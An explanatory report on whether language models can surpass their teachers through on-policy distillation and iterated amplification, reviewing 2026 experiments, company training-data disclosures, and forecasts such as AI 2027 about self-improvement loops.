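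A developer's next base model is often larger than the model that teaches it. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this situation in 2023 and called it weak-to-strong generalization. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model on those labels and measured

$$\frac{\text{student's score} - \text{teacher's score}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher's score}},$$

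where the ceiling is the score of the same large model after fine-tuning on correct labels. A value of 0 means that the student only matched its teacher, and a value of 1 means that the teacher's mistakes did no harm.

Burns and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a teacher at about the level of GPT-2. On language tasks, ordinary fine-tuning recovered about half of the gap between the teacher's performance and that of GPT-4 trained on correct labels. The share rose when they changed the loss to let the student keep confident answers that contradicted its teacher. It was much lower when the task was to predict which chatbot responses people prefer.

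GPT-4 had gained its extra ability in pretraining, and training on the weak labels brought out some of it. Similarly, if a developer trains a new, larger base model on answers from last year's model and it beats that model, most of the improvement may come from the larger base model.

### How a student can exceed a noisy teacher

Suppose a teacher answers yes-or-no questions of a certain kind correctly 70% of the time, and its mistakes are random. A student is trained on the teacher's answers to fifteen similar questions that share the same correct answer. If the student can't memorise each question separately, it learns to give all fifteen the teacher's majority answer. That answer is right about 95% of the time, so the student does better than the teacher because it doesn't copy the teacher's scattered mistakes.

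The student benefits only if it gives its most probable answer. If it instead reproduced the teacher's mixture of right and wrong answers, it would be right about 70% of the time, the same as the teacher.

A teacher's consistent mistakes, like a verifier's, don't cancel out. If the teacher misreads every question that contains a double negative, the student will learn the misreading as a rule. A student with better pretraining might avoid this, because the correct rule is already easy for it to learn.

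### Scores beyond the training problems

DeepSeek and several other developers now merge specialist models by on-policy distillation. Most published scores for merged models come from domains where the specialists were strong. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, also tested students on problems unlike those used for distillation.

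In one experiment, researchers used RL to turn copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B into three mathematics specialists. One trained on GSM8K's school problems, and the other two on the harder MATH and DAPO collections. Each specialist then taught a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B. On GSM8K and MATH-500, the students averaged 97% of their teachers' scores. On harder competition problems from AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, they scored lower than the original Qwen3-8B.

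| Training of Qwen3-8B | Average change on the harder tests |
|---|---|
| RL on one collection (the specialists) | −11.4 points |
| Distillation from one specialist | −8.6 points |
| Mixed RL on several collections | −15.7 points |
| Distillation from several specialists | −11.2 points |
| Distillation from Qwen3-32B | −3.0 points |

The specialists' scores fell more than their students' did, so the students may have inherited some of the damage. But inheritance can't explain the last row, where the teacher, Qwen3-32B, is better than Qwen3-8B on most of these tests, including the hard ones. Its students' scores still fell when they trained on one narrow collection. Across all the mathematics runs, students reached 96% to 103% of their teachers' scores on the easier tests and scored 2% to 16% below the base model on the harder ones.

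Wang and colleagues grouped the tests partly by result. They counted a test as close to the training problems if all three specialists kept more than 97% of the base model's score on it. By definition, then, at least one specialist scored lower than the base model on each of the other tests. The Qwen3-32B result doesn't have this problem because the grouping did not depend on that model's scores.

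A student that learns from a specialist with damaged abilities can't show whether distillation passes on abilities beyond the training problems, so the researchers needed a teacher that had improved on problems it wasn't trained on. They adapted the synthetic arithmetic from Zhang, Neubig and Yue's study of RL, again starting from a small model pretrained on problems with up to 10 operations. They trained it with RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, and the resulting teacher also improved on problems with 15 to 17. A student started from the same pretrained model and learned from this teacher using only problems with 11 to 14 operations.

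The student acquired 93% to 96% of the teacher's improvement on the problems used for distillation, but only 76% to 86% on longer problems. RL had given the teacher an ability that went beyond its training problems, and distillation passed on about four fifths of it. If each of three successive generations kept 80% of such a gain and added nothing, about half would remain.

### Tasks that combine skills

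A merged model could be more useful than separate specialists on tasks that need several skills at once. Wang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B on two skills from stronger outside teachers, then giving it tasks that required both.

Programming and tool use combined fairly well. On the software bugs of SWE-bench Verified, the student scored 8.05%, compared with 6.63% for the base model and 9.84% for the teacher. Programming and long documents combined less well, even though the student improved on each skill separately. It scored 44% on questions about large bodies of code, the same as the base model, while its two teachers scored 50% and 58%. In the third pair, mathematics and long documents, the student improved on one combined test and got slightly worse on the other.

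The students in the three pairs scored 18% to 24% below the best teacher on the combined tasks. Some of that gap is probably because the students were smaller than their teachers. The students scored about one point higher on average than models trained with mixed RL, the older method, so that method didn't close the gap either.

In one small experiment, however, mixed RL did better than distillation. A three-layer network learned two arithmetic operations separately, and the researchers tested it on one followed by the other. Students distilled from RL teachers levelled off at around 80% to 90%. A network trained directly with mixed RL, after brief supervised fine-tuning, eventually passed them. It learned from a verifier that could identify wrong answers, whereas the distilled students had only their imperfect teachers' probabilities to learn from.

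### What removed the forgetting

Wang and colleagues found that combining a stronger teacher with broader training data worked. They kept Qwen3-32B as the teacher but trained the student on a mixture of 90% GSM8K and 10% OpenR1, a more varied set of mathematics problems. The student beat the base model on all five mathematics tests. It matched its teacher on AIME and passed it on AMC 2023, 100% to 95%. For this run, they counted an AIME problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded, whereas their earlier AIME scores were averages over eight attempts. The size of the improvement is therefore hard to compare with the earlier losses.

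A second remedy needed no stronger teacher. While a student was trained in mathematics by the GSM8K specialist, it was also trained on programming prompts with the original Qwen3-8B as its teacher. This raised its AIME 2025 score from 60.8% to 67.5%, above both the base model and the specialist, and lowered its GSM8K score by 0.2 points. Scores improved on five of the eight tests outside the training data.

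Commercial pipelines use far broader data than GSM8K, which should reduce this kind of loss. But the experiments show that a developer can't detect the loss from scores in the trained domains, which are the scores technical reports usually contain.

### Two ceilings for small students

*Solving without Stopping* (2026) examines how far on-policy distillation can take a student beyond its earlier abilities. The teacher was Qwen3-8B, and the students had 4 billion, 1.7 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. Some students answered directly, and others reasoned at length first. Before and after distillation, each student made 48 attempts at every AIME 2026 and AMC 2023 problem and 32 at each of 200 GSM8K problems.

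The table gives averages over the three tests, in percentages. "Many" is the share of problems the student solved at least once. The reasoning students had first learned the format from short example solutions.

| Student | One attempt before | Many before | One attempt after | Many after | Teacher, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, direct | 42.7 | 73.6 | 54.9 | 79.1 | 59.5 |
| 1.7B, direct | 29.4 | 64.6 | 44.0 | 72.5 | 59.5 |
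| 0.6B, direct | 4.8 | 51.2 | 32.8 | 59.3 | 59.5 |
| 4B, reasoning | 53.2 | 76.8 | 65.1 | 85.5 | 85.7 |
| 1.7B, reasoning | 35.8 | 66.4 | 39.2 | 62.8 | 85.7 |
| 0.6B, reasoning | 23.8 | 59.1 | 29.4 | 52.1 | 85.7 |

In every row, the student scores lower with one attempt after distillation than with many attempts before it. The same was true in all 27 combinations of size, training route and test, including a third route in which students first trained on the teacher's own solutions. The researchers call the student's many-attempt score before distillation the first ceiling. The second is the teacher's score, and smaller students ended further below it.

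The first ceiling is less surprising in the top two rows. The teacher solved 59.5% of problems in one attempt, and those students could already solve more than that when given many attempts, so even a perfect copy of the teacher would have stayed under the ceiling. The reasoning students give stronger evidence because their teacher scored 85.7%, well above anything they could reach before, and copying it should have taken them past the ceiling.

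At most an eighth of the improvement came from problems that a student had never solved, and the rest came from problems it had already solved at least once. But the set of solvable problems grew in some cases. On AIME 2026, the 4-billion-parameter reasoning student went from solving 40% of problems at least once to solving 70%. The 0.6-billion-parameter direct student went from 74.5% to 94.5% on GSM8K, which the researchers attributed to learning to write its answer in the expected form.

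### Why rare tokens are hard to teach

Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, give a possible reason for the first ceiling. In on-policy distillation, the size of the push on a token depends on how probable the student already finds it. With $p_j$ for the student's probability of token $j$ and $q_j$ for the teacher's, the change in the token's internal score is proportional to

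$$p_j\left(\log\frac{q_j}{p_j} - \sum_k p_k \log\frac{q_k}{p_k}\right).$$

Suppose a student gives "so" a probability of 0.999 and "but" only 0.001, while its teacher gives each 0.5. The formula yields a push of about 0.007 towards "but". If the student trained on text written by the teacher, the average push would be $q_j - p_j$, or 0.499, over 70 times as large. In on-policy training, the student also writes "but" only once in a thousand times, so it rarely trains on what follows. The method mainly strengthens what the student already does occasionally, much as RL does. This difference may explain why, in Yue and colleagues' tests, training on R1's written traces widened the range of problems a small Qwen model could solve.

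Students in *Solving without Stopping* had this difficulty with a single token, the marker that ends the reasoning. After a few training steps, many of their responses ran on until they hit the length limit. In a typical response of this kind, the teacher never gave the marker a probability above about one in ten million, so nothing pushed the student to stop. When a student did stop, the teacher tended to reinforce the stop if it followed a right answer and suppress it otherwise. About half of the 4-billion-parameter student's early stops followed a right answer, but only 4% of the smallest student's did, so the smallest student was left almost unable to finish. It had often already written the correct value somewhere in its working.

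Armandpour and colleagues also measured whether a teacher's corrections pointed towards tokens that led to right answers. On average, the corrections did so only weakly, and more weakly on attempts that eventually succeeded than on those that failed. Many disagreements between the teacher and student were about style, such as whether to write "four" or "4".

Students improve more when they train on problems of suitable difficulty. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) found in *PACED* that corrections from different problems reinforced one another best when the student solved the problems some of the time, and largely cancelled out when it always or never solved them. Weighting each problem by $s(1-s)$, where $s$ is the student's success rate, raised AIME scores by several points.

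The first ceiling also depends partly on how a student begins. In *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Motwani and colleagues, 2026), weak students sometimes got worse when they started with on-policy distillation. If they first trained on enough text written by the teacher, later on-policy distillation raised their success rates on AIME, including the share of problems solved within 32 attempts. The paper also confirmed that the best available model can be a poor teacher. Students with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters learned a lot from RL-trained models of their own size but little from larger models with higher scores.

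### A second round that failed

Repeated gains over the teacher matter more to a developer than a single gain. In *Bootstrapped On-Policy Distillation*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested for both with Qwen3-4B.

In the first stage of their method, a frozen copy of the model gets a reference solution to each problem and uses it to guide a student that doesn't get one. In the second, the trained student becomes the teacher of a fresh copy of the original model, and neither gets the solution. The amplification in the first stage comes from the reference solutions, as it did from the hints in STaR.

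The last column below gives mean accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025. M0 is the original model, and the later rows show attempts to continue the process.

| Model | Started from | Teacher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | | | 18.33% |
| M1 | M0 | M0 with solutions | 19.44% |
| M2 | M0 | M1 | 23.15% |
| M3 | M0 | M2 | 19.44% |
| M4 | M2 | M2 with solutions | 3.33% |
| M5 | M2 | M4 | 6.11% |
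| M6 | M0 | M4 | 5.19% |

M2 beat its teacher by nearly four points, and the same thing happened on a smaller scale with Qwen3-8B. When M2 became the teacher, its student M3 lost most of that gain. A new first stage starting from M2 ruined the resulting model, M4, and neither of M4's students recovered.

The gain from even the successful round was modest compared with the alternatives. When Wu and colleagues continued the first stage instead of starting a second, accuracy reached 22.22% at step 140, less than a point below M2, then fell to 9.07% by step 200. Stopping at step 140 would have given almost the same result with one stage. All these scores come from models answering without extended reasoning. With reasoning switched on, the original Qwen3-4B scored 61.94% on the same three tests, and the best version trained by the two-stage method scored 63.33%.

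### Six rounds that succeeded

*LoOPSD* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports several rounds of improvement from a different kind of amplified teacher. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and running some of those layers twice, without changing the weights, can improve its answers.

1. The researchers try repeating different blocks of layers and score each version on problems with known answers.
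2. The best versions compete with the ordinary model on separate problems. If none does better, the process stops.
3. The winning version becomes a frozen teacher, and the ordinary model trains to match its probabilities by on-policy distillation.
4. The improved model goes back to step 1.

The student gains some of the benefit of the extra computation while running each layer only once. Qwen3-4B, limited to 128 tokens of reasoning, scored 33.81% on GSM8K after the first round and 50.87% after the sixth. A control model trained for the same number of steps, with an unlooped version of itself as the teacher, reached 26.38%, so the looped teachers helped.

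The tight limits make the gains hard to interpret, because many of the original models' failures may have come from running out of tokens. With a 400-token limit, Qwen3-1.7B rose from 42.30% to 79.61%, but a simpler method that only taught it to reason concisely reached 76.65%. The first round alone brought the model to 78.09%, so later rounds added little in this test. Fan and colleagues saw further gains from later rounds in most of their other tests, and small declines in a few.

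### Whether renewed amplification explains the difference

LoOPSD rebuilt its amplified teacher in every round. M3 learned from a copy of M2 with no new amplification, and its performance dropped. These results suggest that a loop keeps working as long as each round supplies a teacher better than the student.

M4 does not fit this explanation. Its teacher was M2 with access to the reference solutions, so the researchers had renewed the amplification, but M4 still did far worse than any earlier model. The two experiments also differed in other ways.

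| | *Bootstrapped On-Policy Distillation* | *LoOPSD* |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's advantage | Reference solution | Repeated layers |
| Check on each new teacher | None described | Must beat the ordinary model on new problems |
| Student in each round | Sometimes reset to the original | Carried forward |
| Test problems | Competition mathematics | School mathematics, in the six-round test |
| Reasoning limit in training | 1,024 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
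| Limit in testing | 38,912 tokens in total | 128 tokens of reasoning, in the six-round test |
| Training steps per round | 100 | 200 |

The check on each teacher may matter most. A model that can see the solution will write good answers, but its probabilities may be poor guidance for a student that can't see the solution. Wu and colleagues found that the student's most probable tokens overlapped less and less with the teacher's over 200 steps of the first stage. LoOPSD's teacher saw the same text as its student when both used the same prompt. The researchers also stopped if the extra computation no longer helped.

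The growing mismatch is a better explanation for the collapse after step 140 than for M4's result, because M4 began with a teacher built from its own weights. Neither paper changes the differences in the table one at a time, so we don't know their relative importance. In a third case, Xiaomi's second round of specialists, RL renewed the amplification and the student carried forward, but scores rose by only about one or two points.

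### Extrapolating beyond the teacher

Another way to pass the teacher is to change the student's training target. *Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds on the observation that on-policy distillation is equivalent to a form of RL. The reward for a response is the log of the ratio of its probability under the teacher $q$ to its probability under a reference model $p_0$, and a penalty keeps the student close to $p_0$. If the teacher was made by training $p_0$ with RL, the reward measures how much that training raised or lowered the response's probability.

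Yang and colleagues multiply the reward by a factor $\lambda$. The ideal student is then

$$p(y \mid x) \propto q(y \mid x)\left(\frac{q(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}\right)^{\lambda - 1}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the student simply copies the teacher. With $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, it stops partway between the reference model and the teacher. With $\lambda$ above 1, it continues past the teacher in the same direction, which the researchers call reward extrapolation.

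Suppose the teacher's RL raised a success rate from 5% to 80%, which multiplies the odds of success by 76. Under the earlier formula for ideal RL, extrapolating with $\lambda = 1.25$ multiplies the original odds by $76^{1.25}$, or about 224, which gives 92%. A success rate that started at one in a billion would reach 76 in a billion after the teacher's RL and 224 in a billion with extrapolation, which is still useless. In this idealised case, extrapolation has the same effect as running the teacher's RL with a weaker penalty, so it makes the student more reliable but barely raises its ceiling. It would likewise amplify any mistake that RL had reinforced.

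Yang and colleagues trained a mathematics specialist and a programming specialist from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, then distilled them into fresh copies of the original model. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of contest problems and three programming tests.

| Model | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 15.4% | 52.4% |
| Specialist in each domain | 46.0% | 61.2% |
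| Ordinary distillation | 46.5% | 60.8% |
| Extrapolation, $\lambda = 1.25$ | 48.0% | 62.1% |
| Extrapolation, both specialists in one student | 47.7% | 62.0% |

The merged student in the last row beat both specialists, but the student trained with ordinary on-policy distillation did not. Another 100 steps of RL raised the mathematics specialist's score only to 46.9%, so stopping the teacher's training too early does not fully explain the student's gain.

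The margins are two points or less, and Yang and colleagues chose $\lambda = 1.25$ after comparing values on the same tests. At 1.5, training sometimes became unstable and scores fell, probably because the student exploited tokens with unusually large rewards. Students trained by extrapolation also wrote longer responses, so some of the improvement may come from extra computation when answering. When a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model taught the 4-billion-parameter one, extrapolation raised the student's mathematics score from 42.6% to 45.3%, still well below the teacher's 59.7%.

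### The scale of the evidence

Most students in the 2026 experiments had between 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the largest in LoOPSD had about 14 billion. By comparison, DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion. None of these experiments repeats the loop of amplification and distillation at frontier scale, and Yang and colleagues list larger models as future work.

Some of the obstacles could shrink as students get larger, since the smallest students had the most trouble learning to stop and a larger student begins with more right answers to reinforce. Others may persist: Wang and colleagues ran a small preliminary test on the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and did not find that the losses outside the training data became minor. Qwen3-8B also benefited from a stronger teacher, but a frontier developer has no larger model to fill that role and would have to build one by amplifying its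 own model.

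## What OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclose, and what forecasters infer

The largest developers have the models and computing power to run these experiments at frontier scale, but they publish far less about their training than DeepSeek or Xiaomi. Outsiders rely on brief company statements, press reports, and guesses based on the models the companies sell. The boldest claims about the loop rest mostly on such guesses.

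### Branwen's claim about o1

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, made the best-known version of the claim in January 2025. He argued in a comment (quoted in Willison, 2025) that much of the point of a model like OpenAI's o1 was "to generate training data for the next model", not to serve customers. Each problem o1 solved could become a training example for its successor, o3. If o1 found the right answer after many false starts, OpenAI could remove them and train the next model on the clean solution.

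Branwen also explained why a developer would repeat the process. Letting a model search for longer raises its scores quickly at first, but the gains level off, and then only a better model can guide the search to better answers. By then the search has produced the data to train one. A developer might do best to keep its strongest model private, use it to train the next, and sell small distilled versions, so outsiders might never see the models in between.

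Branwen was inferring what OpenAI's staff believed, and he said he did not think that the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI) or was about to. He also wrote that o1-style training might raise benchmark scores only once, after which progress would return to its usual pace, and that this would remain possible until the training clearly improved performance on very different kinds of task.

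Scores have kept rising since then. In September 2026, OpenAI reported on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, that its new flagship model had scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics. The gains in mathematics now look unlikely to have been a single jump, but o1 was already strong there, so the score is weak evidence of the wide transfer that Branwen was waiting for. It also doesn't show that data from earlier models caused the improvement. OpenAI credited years of research and large investments in pretraining, RL and alignment. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company also said that Astra came from its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips.

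### The loop in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario in which the distillation loop helps drive AI progress at a fictional company called OpenBrain. In January 2027, OpenBrain updates its Agent-2 model every day, using data that the previous day's version generated. By March, three huge data centres full of Agent-2 copies produce training data, while two more update the weights. The company then discovers a more efficient form of iterated distillation and amplification, the idea Christiano drew from AlphaGo Zero.

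In the scenario AI 2027, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the fictional company OpenBrain amplifies a model by giving it more time, more tools or many parallel copies, and an equally compute-intensive process selects the best results. OpenBrain then uses RL to train the next model to reach those results directly. AI 2027 therefore uses "distillation" to mean more than copying a teacher's text or probabilities. In the scenario, this process produces Agent-3, which programs better than any person.

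Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that earlier versions of the loop worked on tasks with clear answers, such as mathematics and programming. The scenario therefore depends on models becoming good enough at judging subjective work to extend the loop to many other tasks. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

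An online critic objected to the citation *AI 2027* gives for its claim that self-improvement for general intelligence "had seen minor successes before". The citation links to the iterated amplification paper by Christiano and colleagues, which tested only five narrow algorithmic tasks. A defender replied that the link supports only this remark about the past, not the forecast for 2027. The reply is fair, but it means that the paper doesn't support the forecast, and small algorithmic tasks are still a poor example of general intelligence.

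### Reports about Orion and Claude 3.5 Opus

In August 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI was using Strawberry, the model it later released as o1, to generate training data for a large new model called Orion. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. It did not confirm the report, but said it had developed techniques for training larger models on data derived from smaller ones.

If the report was right, the result was mixed. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4.5 scored 36.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, while GPT-4o scored 9.3% and o3-mini, a small model that reasoned at length, scored 87.3%. GPT-4.5, which answered without such reasoning, may have benefited from a reasoning model's data but remained far behind the best reasoning models in mathematics.

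In the other well-known report, from December 2024, the research firm SemiAnalysis said that Anthropic had finished a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and kept it private. Anthropic had supposedly used it to generate data and judge responses for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Branwen repeated a version of this story as an example of his theory.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training 3.5 Sonnet. He said the training took place nine to twelve months earlier, which fits the original June 2024 version better than the October update that Branwen had in mind. His denial may therefore not cover the update, but the report that a larger model was used to train it remains unconfirmed.

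OpenAI came closer to endorsing Branwen's account in August 2025, at the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck said the company had used earlier models such as o3 to create a synthetic curriculum for GPT-5. He said this foreshadowed a loop in which each generation helps train the next. His statement is better evidence than the earlier reports because it comes from the company, but OpenAI did not publish a comparison with a GPT-5 trained without the curriculum.

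### Teachers at Google and Meta

Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 states that Google trained the smaller models, Flash and below, on a teacher model's token probabilities. To save storage, it kept the probabilities of only a limited number of tokens at each position. Google reported that distillation significantly improved the smaller models' quality. This is ordinary distillation, and the statement doesn't cover the largest Gemini models.

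Meta gave a fuller account of a model that served mainly as a teacher. In April 2025 it announced Llama 4 Behemoth, which had nearly 2 trillion parameters, with 288 billion active for each token. Behemoth taught Llama 4 Maverick, which had 400 billion parameters, with 17 billion active. During pretraining, Maverick learned from both the actual text and the probabilities Behemoth assigned to possible next tokens, and the weight given to each changed as training went on. Meta computed most of these probabilities during Behemoth's own training run, so the same computation helped train both models.

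Meta published Behemoth's scores while the model was still in training, and never released it. Behemoth scored 73.7% on the science test GPQA Diamond and 49.4% on the programming test LiveCodeBench, compared with 69.8% and 43.4% for Maverick. Meta had a private teacher of the kind Branwen described, but its student, Maverick, was much cheaper and, by these figures, slightly weaker.

### Training data summaries in the European Union

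European law now requires developers to publish a summary of the training data for each general-purpose model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the form for this summary has a section on synthetic data. Enforcement began in August 2026, and the forms contain some of the clearest official statements on the subject.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as sources of synthetic data. OpenAI also used specialised internal models and models from other companies, which it doesn't name. It says these models may have written examples for instruction following, reasoning, coding, safety and other purposes, especially where specialised data was scarce. Professionals and outside vendors also created material.

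This confirms part of Branwen's claim, since OpenAI's earlier models generated training data for a later, stronger one. OpenAI also says that Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model, so anything it inherited from GPT-5.6 must have come through data or supervision rather than the weights.

The form doesn't give enough detail to show how much this mattered. OpenAI reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text in total but not how many were written by models, so GPT-5.6 could have supplied anything from a small set of exercises to a large part of the corpus. OpenAI also doesn't say how it selected the synthetic examples, or whether they came from ordinary answers or from long searches with a verifier.

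According to Axios, OpenAI told reporters that Astra was its first model whose training other models supervised in a significant way. The report doesn't specify whether those models graded attempts during RL, which would be part of the loop, or only watched the training run for faults.

Anthropic discloses less. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners, lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training material. Anthropic used the same phrase for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share weights but have different safeguards. "Other models" could mean earlier Claude models, specialist models trained for the purpose, or another company's open models.

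The AI Accountability Lab, a Dublin research group, has graded these disclosures on a scale from A+ to F in *GPAI Training Transparency*.

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | D | F |

The grades cover only the forms. DeepSeek and Microsoft rank lowest in the table, though they explained the training of V4 and Phi-4 in long technical reports. The European Commission designed the form to help copyright holders learn what went into a model, so even a complete form might explain little about how training worked.

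Missing summaries also keep readers from tracing training data from one model generation to the next. AIAL found 80 summaries but none for 46 other models that it thinks need them, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. A reader who learns that GPT-5.6 wrote some of Astra's data can look up the summary for the GPT-5.6 version called Luna, but not for Sol.

### Cheaper models that match expensive ones

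Outsiders often infer distillation when a cheaper model catches up with a larger or more expensive one. Several pairs fit this description in 2026.

| Expensive model | Cheaper model | Performance of the cheaper model | Cost of the cheaper model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Mythos 5 | Similar or somewhat better in most cases | Less than half the price per token |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 5 | Better on 8 of 13 benchmarks | About half |
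| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol | About level on a general index | $1.01 per task, against $6.24 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol | Within half a point on a coding test | About a fifth |

The comparison between the two Mythos models comes from Anthropic. So do the Opus 5 figures, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5 with efficiency, safety improvements* (2026) reported. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reported the other figures. The coding figure comes from OpenAI, and the general index comes from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company.

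Some blogs have called Opus 5 a distilled version of Fable 5, but they offer no evidence. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Opus 5 says the training corpus includes synthetic text, and AIAL's *Claude Opus 5* notes that Anthropic doesn't list the models that generated it. Fable 5 may be one of them. The article *Claude Debuts Another Opus* also found that Anthropic had disclosed little about how it built the model. Launch coverage of GPT-6.2 Sol stresses that the model needs fewer output tokens but doesn't mention a teacher model.

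Opus 5 scored zero on Anthropic's internal test of exploiting software vulnerabilities, at which the Mythos models excel. This gap is consistent with Opus 5 having been trained with or without distillation, because Anthropic intentionally kept cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's training and could have used Fable 5's answers on other subjects while leaving out that one.

Anthropic runs classifiers on Fable 5 to detect outsiders who are collecting the model's answers to train competing models, and passes their requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. It warns that such distillation could spread "near-frontier" capabilities, which is consistent with the view that a distilled model usually doesn't surpass the model it copies.

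Even if distillation produced every cheaper model in the table, the pairs would mainly show that costs are falling. GPT-6.2 Sol matched the September flagship at about a sixth of the cost per task, but users who cared only about getting the best answer already had Astra. Opus 5 shows more than a fall in cost, since it beat Fable 5 on most of the published benchmarks, and Anthropic says it set new records on several outside tests.

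Fable 5's safeguards may explain part of Opus 5's lead over Fable 5. At launch, Fable 5 passed most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, and Frontier-Bench, one of the tests on which Opus 5 led by most, includes chemistry. Substitution also affected a later test of professional work, on which OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI left out nine tasks on which a substitute model had taken over from Fable.

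The best systems also improved in November. On 9 November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced gains in coding, reasoning and vision, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 eight days later. Mynavi News gives these scores on the Artificial Analysis index, with each model at its highest reasoning setting.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 |
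| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | about 57 |

GPT-6.2 Astra set a new best score for OpenAI, about five points above its predecessor, and cost $4.00 per task instead of $6.24. OpenAI's summary of GPT-6 Astra's training data also covers later releases "in the model lifecycle", which may include GPT-6.2. The summary doesn't show whether the five-point gain came from inherited data, more RL or some other change.

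### Four premises about pace

Branwen and *AI 2027* both expect the loop to do more than add one improvement. For it to drive rapid progress over many generations, four things have to hold:

1. Each turn of the loop produces a better teacher.
2. The next model keeps the teacher's gain.
3. Verifiers can still judge the answers as the problems get harder.
4. The computing cost of each turn doesn't grow faster than the benefit.

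AlphaGo Zero met the first condition for weeks, and OpenAI's models have improved with each generation. But if that improvement came mainly from more spending on pretraining, progress would continue without the loop.

Keeping the gain is hardest when a developer trains a new base model, as OpenAI apparently did for Astra, because the new model must relearn everything from data. In the small arithmetic experiment by Wang and colleagues, student models kept about four fifths of a teacher's improvement on problems longer than those used for distillation. Nobody has published a comparable figure for a frontier model.

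One reader of Branwen's comment asked where feedback would come from for tasks other than games, runnable code and formal proofs. Another model could judge the answers, but then the loop might not get past what that model knew. Someone replied that developers should first accept any route to a right answer and insist on sound reasoning later. If only one attempt in a thousand reaches the right answer, requiring every step to be formally valid might leave no examples.

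That would keep the loop going, but when correct attempts are so rare, even a slightly unreliable verifier fills the training set with wrong answers. *AI 2027* assumes that better models will also be better judges. They may be, but their judging has to improve fast enough to keep up with harder problems.

The last condition concerns cost. *AI 2027* describes amplification that uses orders of magnitude more computation than an ordinary answer. Suppose a developer's computing budget grows by a factor of $b$ each year, and each turn of the loop costs $k$ times as much as the one before. In the long run, one turn takes about

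$$\frac{\ln k}{\ln b} \text{ years.}$$

If the budget doubles every year and each turn costs twice as much as the last, the developer completes one turn a year. If each turn costs four times as much as the last, a turn takes two years. Turns keep getting faster only if their cost stays roughly level while the budget grows, for example because researchers find cheaper methods.

### Constant and shrinking gains

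Small differences in the gain per turn lead to very different forecasts. Suppose the first turn of amplification adds 10 points on a scale with no upper limit. The table compares three ways the gains could continue.

| Turns completed | Constant gain | Gain halves each turn | Constant gain, but 80% inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 20 | 15 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 30 | 17.5 | 19.5 |
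| 5 | 50 | 19.4 | 26.9 |
| 10 | 100 | 20.0 | 35.7 |
| Limit | none | 20 | 40 |

If every turn of the loop adds 10 points, ten turns add 100. If the gain instead halves with each turn, the first two turns supply three quarters of all the progress the loop will ever make.

In the last column, amplification adds 10 points every time, but each new model starts again and inherits only 80% of what its teacher had gained in total. After $n$ turns the gain is

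$$G_n = 0.8\,(G_{n-1} + 10) = 40\,(1 - 0.8^n).$$

Progress stops at 40 points, when each handover loses as much ability as amplification adds. A steady supply of better teachers is therefore not enough to sustain progress if each handover loses some of their ability.

After two turns, the totals are 20, 15 and about 14 points. These could easily be confused if test scores are noisy, especially the last two, even though their limits differ by a factor of two. Most small experiments have run for only a few rounds, and their gains have usually shrunk. AlphaGo Zero's long run was closer to the first column, but it had exact rules to judge each game.

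Public data on large models covers more generations but does not separate the causes. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Clark cites measurements by the testing organisation METR of the task length at which models succeed half the time. Task length here means the time a skilled person would need to do the task.

| Year | Task length | Doublings since the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 30 seconds | |
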